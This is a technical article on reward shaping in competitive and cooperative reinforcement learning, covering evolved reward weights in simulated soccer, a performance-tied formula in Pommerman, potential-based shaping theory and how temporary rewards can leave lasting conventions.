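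The finished agents had Elo ratings well above those of strong human players. The best comparison agents with hand-tuned reward weights leveled off below the strong human players, and those trained only on winning learned nothing. These results are good evidence that the agents needed some dense reward, but weaker evidence for evolving the weights, because the finished agents also had a different network design and trained in a population instead of by ordinary self-play.

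### Four soccer rewards with separate horizons

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to two-against-two soccer in a physics simulator. The players were much simpler than the sumo humanoids. Each had a spherical body with two fixed arms and a box for a head, and it could accelerate forward or backward, turn and jump. It kicked by spinning so that an arm hit the ball. A match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

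The agents had four rewards:

| Reward | Type | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Sparse | A goal for the agent's team |
| Conceding | Sparse | A goal against it, as a penalty |
| Player to ball | Dense | The player's speed toward the ball, counted as zero if it moves away |
| Ball to goal | Dense | The ball's speed toward the center of the opponents' goal |

The player-to-ball reward gets a beginner moving but is a poor measure of good soccer. Both teammates earn it by running at the ball, even if they get in each other's way. And since there is no penalty for moving away, a player could in principle earn it repeatedly by backing off and running in again.

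Each reward had its own weight and its own discount factor. If reward $j$ has weight $\alpha_j$ and discount factor $\gamma_j$, an agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{4}\alpha_j\sum_{t}\gamma_j^{\,t}\,r_{j,t}\right].$$

The separate discount factors let an agent plan over a long horizon for goals and a short one for running to the ball, which a single discount factor, as in OpenAI Five, can't do. The players chose an action every 0.05 seconds, so a discount factor of 0.99 would give a horizon of 5 seconds and 0.999 would give 50. A goal 20 seconds away would keep 67 percent of its value with the longer horizon and less than 2 percent with the shorter one.

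### How winning changed the weights

Liu and colleagues trained 32 agents at once and drew four at random for each match, so every agent played with and against many others. They rated the agents by Elo, using only wins, draws and losses.

An agent could first be replaced after learning from 2 billion frames of play, and again after every further 400 million. The program picked another agent at random and used their ratings to estimate the first agent's chance of winning. If the estimate was below 47 percent, the first agent copied the other's network. It also had a separate 50 percent chance of copying each of the other's training settings, including the reward weights and discount factors. Each setting then had a 10 percent chance of being randomly changed by about 20 percent.

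This process changes the weights slowly. In a run of 50 billion frames, an agent is considered for replacement about 120 times. Even if it lost every comparison, each setting would mutate only about 12 times. Twelve cuts of 20 percent would leave a weight at 7 percent of its original value. Copying among agents that started with different weights can speed up the change, but mutations that multiply a weight never reduce it to exactly zero the way the sumo schedule did.

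The player-to-ball reward quickly became less important relative to the others. Its horizon shortened once the agents had learned basic movement, while the horizons for goals and for moving the ball toward the goal lengthened. The population shifted from immediate individual rewards toward the result of the match, without anyone scheduling the change.

The penalty for conceding first fell toward zero and recovered only near the end of training. The ratings treated goals for and against symmetrically, counting a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. So for a long stretch, the agents that won the most matches were training on a reward that largely ignored half of the true objective. One possible reason is that a match ended at the first goal, so scoring also prevented conceding. Early opponents may also have been too weak at shooting for defense to matter much.

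### From chasing the ball to passing it

The agents' play changed along with the weights. They first learned to run at the ball as fast as they could, and teammates crowded around it. Later they ran at it less directly, spread out more and kicked it up the field. The overall frequency of passes stayed the same, but passes of more than 10 meters became much more common, eventually as common as interceptions over that distance.

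Liu and colleagues also tested passing in a staged situation. One player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and a teammate waited on the left or the right. They ran 100 trials for each side and counted passes and interceptions in the first five seconds.

| Version of the agent | Teammate's side | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 billion steps | Left | 0 | 100 |
| After 5 billion steps | Right | 31 | 90 |
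| After 80 billion steps | Left | 76 | 24 |
| After 80 billion steps | Right | 56 | 27 |

None of the four rewards mentions a teammate, so the passing must have developed because it helped the agents score, or at least move the ball toward the goal. Fading the player-to-ball reward probably helped, because agents then gave up less reward by staying away from the ball. But the agents were also gaining experience and meeting better opponents, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

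The dense rewards still influenced the trained agents. Early in a match, when neither team had an advantage, the two dense rewards made up most of the future reward the agents predicted. The goal rewards dominated only when one team had a clear chance to score.

### What the soccer experiments left out

The soccer experiments added one training component at a time. Replacement of weak agents began at 2 billion steps and improved play soon after. Adding the two dense rewards let the agents beat a randomly moving opponent much earlier, and teams trained with these rewards also did better in a final tournament.

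Agents with the separate discount factors reached an average lead of 0.2 goals over a fixed set of test teams after 15 billion steps, while agents with a single discount factor took 35 billion. They later did worse than the single-discount agents against those test teams, but had the highest rating in the tournament among the newly trained teams.

The experiments lack the most useful comparison for this question, between evolving and fixed reward weights, because every agent with dense rewards had evolving weights. Liu and colleagues write that evolution reduced the tendency of dense rewards to produce poor policies. The way the weights changed makes this plausible, but a direct test would need a population that kept copying its best networks while the reward weights stayed constant. Another population could follow a fixed schedule, such as the average path of the evolved weights. If it did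 as well as the population with evolving weights, the benefit would come from the schedule that evolution found, and later runs could reuse that schedule without repeating the search.

### Noisy matches and circular rankings

A soccer match is a noisy test of a reward weight. Ignoring draws, it takes about 1,100 games to distinguish a 47 percent win rate from 50 percent at two standard errors. Pairing each agent with a random teammate makes the difference harder to detect, because a weak agent is only half of its team. If a team's strength is the average of its players' ratings, an agent that would win 47 percent of its games alongside a copy of itself wins about 48.5 percent with an average partner, and detecting that difference takes around 4,400 games.

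Liu and colleagues therefore let each match change the ratings very little. An expected win rate of 47 percent corresponds to a gap of 21 Elo points. With the step size of 32 that is common in chess, a single win between equally rated players opens a gap of 32 points, so one unlucky loss could have made an agent eligible for replacement. With their step size of 0.1, an agent would have to beat an opponent that started with the same rating more than 200 times in a row to open a 21-point gap. Ratings that change this slowly also take a long time to reflect a real improvement.

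Playing more matches doesn't help when teams beat each other in a circle. The researchers had trained ten teams by various methods to serve as test opponents. Among three of them, A avoided defeat against B in 59.7 percent of games, B avoided defeat against C in 71.1 percent, and C avoided defeat against A in 65.3 percent. Yet the Elo ratings put B first and A fifth, which would suggest that B usually beats A. In a population with cycles like this, a reward weight can spread because it suits the opponents that are common at the time, then lose its advantage once they disappear.

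Jaderberg and colleagues name two further weaknesses of the method: populations tend to lose diversity, and selection is greedy. Greedy selection could be a particular problem when fading a dense reward. If lowering the reward's weight makes an agent worse before making it better, selection may remove that agent before the benefit appears. In the soccer experiments, however, agents had 400 million frames between comparisons, which gave a change some time to improve their play.

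The method also requires training many agents. In the soccer tournament, each finalist came from a population of 32 agents that had each processed at least 50 billion frames, for a total of at least 1.6 trillion. Only part of this is overhead, since the agents served as one another's opponents, and a designer tuning a timetable by trial and error would also need many runs.

### When extra rewards made humanoids worse

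Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, tested something close to adding rewards freely while evolving their weights, and found that the extra rewards hurt. In principle, an extra reward should do little damage in such a setup, because selection can lower the weight of a harmful one.

The players in this second soccer project were humanoids with 56 controllable joint movements. They first learned to imitate about 105 minutes of recorded human movement, then practiced four drills: following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target. Finally, they played full two-against-two matches in populations of 16. During the matches, training penalized them for moving too differently from the policies they had learned in the drills, and the strength of this penalty evolved too.

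The match rewards resembled the earlier four, except that only the teammate closest to the ball was rewarded for moving toward it, so a second player had no direct incentive to join in. Teammates still crowded the ball for about the first 24 hours of training. By the end, when at least one teammate was near the ball, both were near it less than 15 percent of the time. The earlier players had learned to spread out even though both got this reward, but here the designers had built some of the division of labor into the reward.

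Liu and colleagues compared four versions of the system and trained three populations of each:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Drills and the two dense rewards | Best overall |
| The same, plus two rewards for coordination | Good, but generally worse |
| Drills, with rewards only for goals | Very poor; the players scored but moved slowly and couldn't get up after falling |
| Dense rewards without drills | Poor; two populations rolled across the field and one hit the ball with its hands |

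The two coordination rewards were for kicking the ball toward a teammate and for spreading out to control more of the field. They made little difference to most of the measured behavior, but the ball's average speed toward the opponents' goal was about 30 percent lower with them. This makes sense, because passing to a teammate is often not the fastest way to move the ball toward the goal. The standard players had learned to pass and to move into space without any reward for it, presumably when it helped them win.

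With ideal selection, the two new weights would have shrunk until the agents played about as well as the standard version. Liu and colleagues suggest that population-based training had trouble with the larger number of settings, perhaps because 16 agents were too few. The standard version had 13 evolving settings for its rewards and drills, not counting others such as learning rates. Two more rewards, each with a weight and a discount factor, brought the number to 17, one more than the number of agents. Selection acts on all of an agent's settings together, so a harmful weight can survive because the same agent has a good learning rate.

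This project did improve how it measured success. Each team consisted of two copies of the same agent, so the result no longer depended on a random partner. The project also rated agents by *Nash averaging* instead of Elo. Nash averaging measures each agent against an equilibrium mixture of the population, so having many similar, easily beaten opponents in the population doesn't raise an agent's score. But the rating still depends on which strategies the population contains.

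Selection did not phase out the dense rewards here either. For most of one passage of play that the researchers examined, the reward for moving toward the ball made up the largest part of a trained agent's predicted future reward. The part for scoring rose just before a successful shot.

### A formula tied to performance

Huynh and colleagues took a simpler approach for Pommerman, a video game in which two teams of two try to blow each other up with bombs. The players start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board, separated by wooden walls. A beginner has to bomb through these walls before it can reach an opponent, and its own bombs can kill it.

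They kept the sumo formula but calculated $\alpha$, the weight of the exploration reward, from the agent's recent results:

$$\alpha = 1-\tanh(1.2\,x).$$

Here $x$ is the average number of opponents that die per game, which ranges from 0 to 2. The function $\tanh$ rises from 0 toward 1, steeply at first and then more slowly. The exploration reward was 0.1 points for picking up an item and 0.005 for placing a bomb. The match reward was 1 point for each dead opponent, −1 for dying and −1 for a tie.

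| Opponent deaths per game | $\alpha$ | Value of an item | Value of an opponent's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.046 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.017 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.98 |

At the start, the agent is rewarded only for exploring and is not penalized for dying, so it can experiment with bombs without learning to avoid them. (The paper's text once gives the initial $\alpha$ as 0, but the formula gives 1, which also fits the behavior the paper describes.) Most of the shift to the match reward comes early. By the time the agent's opponents lose one player per game, the match reward has 83 percent of the weight.

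Unlike a timetable, the formula can raise the weight again. The agent trained against three kinds of scripted opponents and moved on to the next kind when it won 55 percent of its games. The first kind stood still, and the agent could beat them after about 5 million time steps. The second kind moved around and dodged explosions. The agent's results dropped, $\alpha$ went up, and the agent went back to collecting items and placing bombs until it found ways to catch the new opponents.

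An agent with a linear schedule also passed the first stage after about 5 million steps but then got stuck in the second. Huynh and colleagues say this happened because the schedule couldn't restore the exploration reward, though they acknowledge that a better-tuned linear schedule could have done better. A linear schedule that restarted with each new kind of opponent would also have been a stronger baseline, because it too would have restored the exploration reward. The comparison shows that a poorly timed fade can leave an agent stuck, but it doesn't show that a designer needs a performance formula to avoid this.

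The formula also uses opponent deaths to measure skill, but opponents in Pommerman can blow themselves up. The third kind of scripted opponent placed bombs at random, so some of its deaths probably had nothing to do with the agent. Those deaths would still lower the exploration reward.

### Why the formula stopped before self-play

Huynh and colleagues used the formula only against scripted opponents and switched to the match reward alone for self-play. The formula always leaves at least 2 percent of the weight on exploration, so removing that weight entirely required a separate decision.

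A rise in kills means that an agent has improved if its opponent is scripted, but not necessarily if its opponent is a copy of itself, which is a good reason not to use this formula in self-play. If one team wipes out the other without losses in every game, two equal teams each average one kill per game, whether they are beginners or experts. The weight of the exploration reward would then stay at 0.17. It could even rise as the agents improved, because if both teams got better at dodging bombs, fewer players would die, and the formula would increase the weight as if the agents had become worse.

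Selection avoids this problem because it only requires knowing which of two agents is currently better, whereas a formula requires a measure of skill that doesn't shift when the agent's opponents change. Designers could get such a measure by regularly testing the agent against a fixed set of opponents. They would have to replace that set once the agent beat all of them, and a strategy that does well against the set may still fail against other opponents.

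In the Pommerman self-play stage, five learning agents played alongside the three scripted ones, and an agent that won less than 45 percent of its games could be replaced by a stronger one. Over 200 million steps, the agents' ratings rose from 1,040 to 1,160. The final agent won 96 percent of its games against one of the best learning agents of the 2018 competition and 88 percent against another, but only 2 to 30 percent against programs that searched ahead or let teammates communicate. These results are for the whole system, and no agent trained with a linear schedule went through the same self-play for comparison.

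### Adaptive weights since 2025

Research on adaptive reward weights has continued, mostly in robotics. *Reward Training Wheels* and three other recent papers take different approaches, but none tested its method in a competitive game.

| Method | What changes the weight | Task |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Training Wheels* | A "teacher" program adjusts the extra rewards to the learner's current ability | Robotics |
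| *LaGEA* | The extra reward shrinks as the success rate rises, and applies only after failures | Robot manipulation |
| *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* | Penalties adjust during training to keep the robot within set limits | Four-legged walking |
| *Decoupling Task and Behavior* | Training has two stages with different rewards | Robotics |

*LaGEA* (2025) is the closest to the Pommerman formula. Its dense reward comes from a model that interprets images and text, and it could outweigh the reward for completing the task. *LaGEA* therefore lowers the dense reward's weight as a running average of the robot's success rate rises. The dense reward applies only to failures, so a successful robot can't earn more by lingering to collect it, whereas a sumo wrestler could do so with its standing bonus.

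*Reward Training Wheels* (2025) replaces the hand-written formula with a second learner that acts as a teacher. Bahrpeyma's review of the field, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports that a teacher of this kind improved on manually designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a physical vehicle.

*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) covers extra reward terms that the designer wants to keep, such as a penalty for tilting too far. A simulated four-legged robot trained only to walk broke its posture limits with an estimated probability of 0.85. With adaptive penalties, it almost never broke them, and its final walking reward was statistically indistinguishable from that of the unrestricted robot. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) rejects fixed limits and treats the extra terms as a trade-off against task performance.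 It also describes earlier work in which walking robots first learned locomotion, then trained with gradually increasing weights on other costs. This reverses the sumo schedule and suits a designer who cares about how the robot moves as well as whether it succeeds.

Measured performance is a useful guide for choosing the extra reward, but none of the methods Bahrpeyma reviewed both uses it this way and provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Nothing in theory rules out such a method. Bahrpeyma also describes a feedback loop in which the extra reward changes what the agent learns, and the agent's results then change the extra reward. There is no general theory of when this loop is stable.

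The robots have an advantage over self-play agents because a robot's success rate means roughly the same thing throughout training. Some parts of a competitive game can be measured in a similar way. A designer training a sumo humanoid could regularly test whether it stays upright without an opponent, and lower the standing bonus when it does. This would tie the fade to a fixed standard, though staying upright alone is easier than doing so while an opponent pushes.

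## Can a reward that has been removed still affect the final policy?

A removed reward can still affect which policy the agent ends up with. Once the dense reward's weight reaches zero, the best sumo policies are the ones that get the best match results, whatever the designers rewarded earlier. But training changes a policy in small steps, and the dense reward affects which policy those steps start from when the fade ends.

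The theory of reward shaping mostly concerns the best policies. It explains when a designer can leave a dense reward in place permanently without doing harm. It guarantees much less about which policy the agents will learn, especially when several learn together.

### Rewards that leave the best policies unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a designer can add a reward without changing the best policies if the reward has a particular form. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*. For moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent gets

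$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For a penalty kicker, the potential could be minus the distance to the ball in meters. Ignoring discounting, the kicker then earns 1 point for moving a meter closer and loses 1 for moving a meter away. Unlike the soccer reward of Liu and colleagues, a potential-based reward gives players no net gain for repeatedly backing off and running in again, because each retreat loses as many points as the next approach earns.

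Over a match of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last terms remain. If every final state has a potential of 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so this total is the same for every policy and doesn't change which policies are best.

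Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling all rewards, can make a worse policy look best, though it may do no harm in a particular game. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the converse relies on an assumption about how the environment can move between states, and that Porteus described related transformations in 1975.

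The guarantee makes a potential-based reward less informative for beginners. In the earlier example, the kicker misses four penalties and ends up 6, 5, 3 and 2 meters from the ball. A reward based on the final distance separates the four attempts, but a potential-based reward gives all four the same total if they start from the same place. It can still help, because PPO's updates also depend on what happens shortly after each action. Early in training, the program's estimate of the expected return doesn't yet account for the potential, so a step toward the ball turns out better than estimated and is reinforced. This effect disappears once the estimate is accurate, so a potential-based reward helps only temporarily, even if the designer never removes it.

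### Why a standing bonus doesn't qualify

A sumo humanoid gets 5 points for each step it stays up and −5 for each step it stays down. No potential function $\Phi$ can produce these rewards. With a discount factor of 0.995, staying up gives $-0.005\,\Phi(\text{up})$, so $\Phi(\text{up})$ would have to be −1,000 and, by the same calculation, $\Phi(\text{down})$ would have to be +1,000. Falling over would then give $0.995\times 1{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}995$ points, but the actual reward is −5.

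The standing bonus doesn't qualify as potential-based shaping, even for a humanoid that never falls. With a potential of −1,000 for standing and 0 for the end of the match, the formula would add a reward of 1,000 when the match ended, exactly replacing the bonuses the agent could no longer collect. The sumo reward has no such term, so an agent that wins early misses the remaining bonuses.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on rewards written by language models, describes the same problem in general terms, explaining that bonuses given at every step can favor longer episodes. It adds that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which course of action an agent prefers.

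### Why OpenAI Five's reward had no guarantee

Berner and colleagues write that they modeled OpenAI Five's reward "loosely after" potential-based shaping, but that the method's guarantees "do not apply here." They don't explain why, but their reward table suggests several reasons.

- The penalty for being in the wrong lane accumulates every second, like the standing bonus.
- A hero keeps its points for gold after it spends or loses the gold. If the potential were the gold in hand, the hero would have to give the points back.
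- The game-time factor changes the value of a gain or loss during the game. A hero that loses health at the start and regains the same amount ten minutes later recovers only 60 percent of the points.
- A team keeps its points for towers and gold when the game ends. With a potential of 0 for every final state, it would have to return them.

Subtracting the enemy's reward and sharing rewards within a team don't cause a problem, because if every hero's reward were potential-based, sums and differences of those rewards would be too.

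OpenAI Five still received a dense reward at the end of training, so the policy that earned the most reward wasn't necessarily the one most likely to win. The sumo agents no longer had this problem after iteration 500, because their dense reward was gone, but it may still have affected which policy they reached.

### Several agents and changing potentials

When several agents learn at once, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so researchers look for equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that potential-based rewards leave these equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive them. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the sum above still applies, so every policy available to an agent gets the same extra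 total and the agent has no new reason to switch.

The proof requires the shaping reward to use the same discount factor as the learning rule. It also doesn't guarantee that agents will reach the same equilibrium with and without shaping.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small two-agent game. The first agent can take a safe option, worth 9 points. Otherwise both agents choose between two actions, and they get 10 points if their choices match and −10 if they don't. The safe option and the two ways to match are the game's three equilibria. The researchers trained each kind of agent 100 times.

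| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To match, in 72 percent of cases |
| Potential that favors matching | To match, in 100 percent |
| Potential that favors a mismatch | The safe option; they never settled on matching |
| Ordinary bonuses, the largest for a mismatch | To mismatch |

The ordinary bonus for a mismatch was 30 points, so a mismatch was worth 20 points after the penalty, twice as much as a match. This created a new equilibrium. The bad potential could not create one, but it still led the agents to the safe option, which was worse than matching.

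For Q-learning, the method these agents used, Devlin and Kudenko also proved that shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to starting the agent with different estimates of each state's value, which extends an earlier result for single agents. Such a reward therefore affects the agent only through where learning starts. In the game above, changing the starting point alone moved the success rate from 72 percent to either 100 or 0.

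Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantees to potentials that change during training. The reward becomes

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t),$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent reached the two states. The condition is that the program subtracts the potential that the earlier state had when the agent visited it, not the one it has now. The terms then still cancel.

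To test this, the researchers drew a new random potential each time an agent entered a state, so the extra reward kept changing. A single agent in a maze still learned the shortest route of 41 steps, but took longer. In a version of the matching game with a safe option worth 5, the random potentials changed which equilibrium the agents reached, even though they contained no useful information. Agents without shaping learned to match less than 10 percent of the time, while agents with random potentials did so more often and never settled on a mismatch.

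A designer can therefore fade out a potential-based reward, or tie its weight to an agent's results, without losing the guarantee. The simplest way is to change the weight only between matches, which is practically what the sumo schedule did. But the sumo reward wasn't potential-based, and even if it had been, the guarantee would not have covered which equilibrium the wrestlers reached.

### Two conventions

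A simple team game shows how a temporary reward can have a permanent effect. Two teammates each choose A or B. Each gets 1 point if both choose A, 0.8 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. A could stand for passing to the left and B for passing to the right, where left is slightly better but agreeing matters most.

Let $p$ be the chance that a player's teammate chooses A. Choosing A is then worth $p$ on average and choosing B is worth $0.8(1-p)$. A is better when

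$$p > \frac{0.8}{1.8} \approx 0.44.$$

Two beginners that choose at random have a $p$ of 0.5. For them, A is worth 0.5 and B only 0.4, so both gradually choose A more often.

Suppose the designer gives each player a temporary bonus of 0.5 for choosing B, perhaps because B is easier to learn. When both players are equally likely to choose A or B, B is now worth 0.9, so they start to choose B more often. Suppose also that in each round of training, each player's log-odds of choosing A, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, change by a tenth of the difference in value between A and B. The outcome depends on how long the bonus lasts.

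| Rounds with the bonus | Chance of A when it ends | Where the players end up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | A |
| 3 | 0.47 | A |
| 5 | 0.446 | A |
| 6 | 0.433 | B |
| 10 | 0.38 | B |

If the bonus ends after five rounds, the players return to A, but they take more than a hundred further rounds to do so. If it ends after six, they settle on B and get 0.8 points per round instead of 1 for as long as they play, even though their reward function is now the same as that of a team that settled on A. Neither player can do better by switching alone, because a player that chooses A while its teammate chooses B gets nothing.

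Fading the bonus gradually wouldn't remove the threshold, but the result would then depend on both the size of the bonus and how long it lasted. A temporary reward can also help. If the players had started with a $p$ of 0.4, they would have drifted to B without a bonus, but a short bonus for A would have taken them to the better convention.

### Conventions in trained teams

The same thing can happen with neural networks, which also learn by small improvements. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier proofs show only that policy-gradient learners converge to a stable equilibrium if they start close enough to it. The proofs don't determine which equilibrium the learners will approach. The paper's method takes into account how the other agents will learn, which under certain conditions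 makes the agents more likely to reach a chosen equilibrium.

More training won't necessarily correct a bad choice. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyzes a cooperative game in which agents that learn independently and keep exploring settle on an equilibrium worth 3 points, although another is worth 4. The 3-point equilibrium loses less when a teammate makes a mistake. According to the paper, more data, a larger network or a better learning rate would not close the gap. The agents need something to steer them toward the better equilibrium, such as optimistic starting estimates. A dense reward based on a well-chosen fixed potential could also do this, because it is equivalent to changing the starting estimates.

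In experiments, self-play teams tend to adopt whatever convention they find first. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trained a population of agents on a game with four conventions, some easier to find by random exploration than others. Most of the population adopted the easiest one, and only a few policies used the hardest. A dense reward changes what agents try early in training, so it can also change which conventions are easy to find.

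The closest parallel to the sumo schedule in a team game comes from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) gave self-play agents extra reward for actions such as putting an onion in a pot, and reduced it linearly to zero. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) also fades its extra reward, over 60 million steps, but keeps the reward for deliveries at full weight throughout instead of phasing it in.

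Agents trained together in Overcooked often develop habits that only their own teammates understand. *OvercookedV2* (2025), which uses a harder version of the game, describes agents that put an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal. With an unfamiliar partner, these agents sometimes stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), agents trained with a standard method scored 18.5 with their own team and 3.0 with new partners.

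These results show that conventions can be arbitrary and hard to change, but they don't show that the temporary reward determined which conventions emerged. To test that, researchers would have to train many teams with different temporary rewards, remove the rewards and compare the conventions that remained. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) does part of this by training Overcooked agents with ten different sets of extra rewards. But its purpose is to make agents better at cooperating with unfamiliar partners, not to find out whether a habit outlasts the reward that produced it.

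### Why zero-sum games are different

All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, have the same value, so a habit left over from a removed reward can't trap the players in an equilibrium with a worse value. To see why, suppose that player 1 gets $v$ points on average in one equilibrium and $w$ in another. Player 1's strategy from the first equilibrium guarantees at least $v$ against any opponent, because otherwise player 2 would have had a reason to switch. Similarly, player 2's strategy from the second equilibrium holds player 1 to at most $w$. If the players use these two strategies against each other, player 1 gets at least $v$ and at most $w$, so $v \le w$. Swapping the two equilibria gives $w \le v$, so the values are equal.

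In the example of the two conventions above, both players gain or lose together. If they settle on B, both are worse off, and neither benefits from exploiting the mistake. A zero-sum game offers some protection because a player can gain by exploiting the other's bad habit. If the opponent learns to do this, the player with the habit will start losing matches because of it, and training will start to discourage it.

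A removed reward can still affect a zero-sum game in other ways. If two openings are equally good, an early bonus can decide which one the agent uses. Two equilibrium strategies with the same value can also differ in how well they do against weak players, which affects their ratings. A dense reward can also make agents learn faster. This may have been its main effect in the war game of Straka and colleagues, where the lead of the agents with a shaped reward shrank as training continued.

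The result about equal values also applies only at an equilibrium, and trained agents may be far from one. New opponents beat one of the released sumo wrestlers 88 percent of the time by kneeling. An early habit can survive if no opponent in training punishes it, and new opponents may then be able to exploit it.

Some learners never settle on one strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a simple learner that keeps shifting toward whatever currently works best can circle the equilibrium indefinitely. In an idealized version, the size of the circle depends on where the learner started, so an early reward could affect how unbalanced its play remains at any given moment, although that play would balance out on average over time.

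### Team games and sumo with penalized draws

A Dota 2 match is zero-sum between the two teams, but each team has five heroes that must coordinate. The argument about equal values treats a team as a single player that can change all five heroes' behavior at once. If the heroes improve only one at a time, they can get stuck with a plan that they should abandon together, like the players who settled on B. OpenAI Five's heroes shared one network, so an update could change all five together, which makes getting stuck less likely but still possible. The timing of changes may also have mattered, as in the Divine Rapier episode, but several conditions differed when that item was introduced, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

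Sumo has only two players, but both lose 1,000 points in a draw, so it isn't a zero-sum game. Suppose each wrestler can either attack or wait. If both attack, each is equally likely to win. If both wait, they draw. If only one attacks, the attacker wins 40 percent of the time. Ignoring discounting, the average rewards are as follows, with the first wrestler's listed first.

| | Second wrestler attacks | Second wrestler waits |
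|---|---|---|
| **First wrestler attacks** | 0, 0 | −200, +200 |
| **First wrestler waits** | +200, −200 | −1000, −1000 |

In one equilibrium the first wrestler attacks and the second waits, and in another the roles are reversed. The wrestler that waits gets 200 points on average and the attacker loses 200. The attacker can't do better by waiting too, because it would lose 1,000 in a draw. If training on the standing bonus leaves one wrestler slightly more likely to wait, that wrestler may end up with the better role.

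If a draw were worth 0, the game would be zero-sum, and each wrestler would do best to wait, no matter what the other did. The draw penalty makes the game non-zero-sum, so different equilibria may have different values.

Bansal and colleagues saw something similar in one of their sumo runs. One wrestler learned to charge, while the other tried to trick it by stepping aside at the edge of the ring. They don't say whether this was an equilibrium or what started it.

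The wrestlers can't specialize like this if one network controls both and has no way to assign the roles. In the example, such a network would be in equilibrium if it attacked 80 percent of the time. Each wrestler would then lose 40 points on average, because 4 percent of the matches would still end in a draw.

### Experiments on early rewards

Single-agent experiments give more direct evidence, because researchers have changed only the timing of a reward. *From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared four schedules for the same potential-based reward, which depended on how close an agent was to its goal. Agents got the reward never, always, only early in training, or only later. In the last two schedules, the switch came about a twelfth, a sixth or a quarter of the way through training. The table gives performance scores, with a range where the three switching times produced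 different results.

| Task | Never | Always | Early only | Later only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaching for a target | 0 | 64 | 0 | 66–94 |
| Cart balancing a pole while moving to a goal | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.4–1.6 | 3.2–14.6 |
| Cross-shaped maze, one of three goals | 58 | 69 | 52–57 | 70–77 |
| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 16.1–17.6 | 21.9–25.8 |

In theory, all four schedules have the same best policies, so the large differences come from what the agents managed to learn. The robot arm that got the dense reward only early did no better than one that never got it. It probably still couldn't reach the target reliably when the dense reward stopped, so it rarely earned any reward that would have preserved what it had learned.

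Here, the temporary reward did not have a permanent effect. An early lesson survives more easily if the remaining reward supports it. A sumo humanoid that forgets how to stand keeps losing matches, so the match result reinforces standing after the bonus is gone. The sumo bonus reached zero after a similar share of training, but it faded gradually, whereas Park and colleagues switched rewards abruptly.

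*Decoupling Task and Behavior* found a large lasting effect in simulated robots. One group trained from the beginning on a reward that combined the task with penalties for behavior such as jerky movement. The other trained on the task alone before the penalties were phased in, so both groups finished with the same reward. With a penalty weight of 0.25 in four robot-arm tasks, the first group succeeded 62.1 percent of the time and the second 97.6 percent. Early penalties can teach a robot to avoid moving before it has learned how movement helps with the task. The first phase had to reach a minimum length, but after that the exact time of the switch made no significant difference. The two-convention game has the same kind of threshold.

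### Experiments on early data

Early experience can also persist because the training program stores it. *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting* (2025) describes *primacy bias*, the tendency of deep reinforcement learning agents to give too much weight to their first experiences. Many learning methods keep past experience in a *replay buffer* and train on it repeatedly, which makes the bias worse. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) found that resetting the network wasn't enough to remove the bias, because the old data was still in the buffer.

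*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) measured how long the effect of a removed reward can last. Its learners spent 2,000 generations in a sandbox that rewarded only completing a task, then 20,000 generations learning proper conduct from humans. At the end, a network that kept replaying all its experience still broke the rules about 10 percent of the time.

These results apply only partly to the sumo agents and OpenAI Five, because PPO trains on recent games and then discards them. In self-play, however, a removed reward can still affect training through the older versions that agents face as opponents. A wrestler that still faces versions trained on the standing bonus has to keep beating them, which can preserve skills that work mainly against opponents that stand still.

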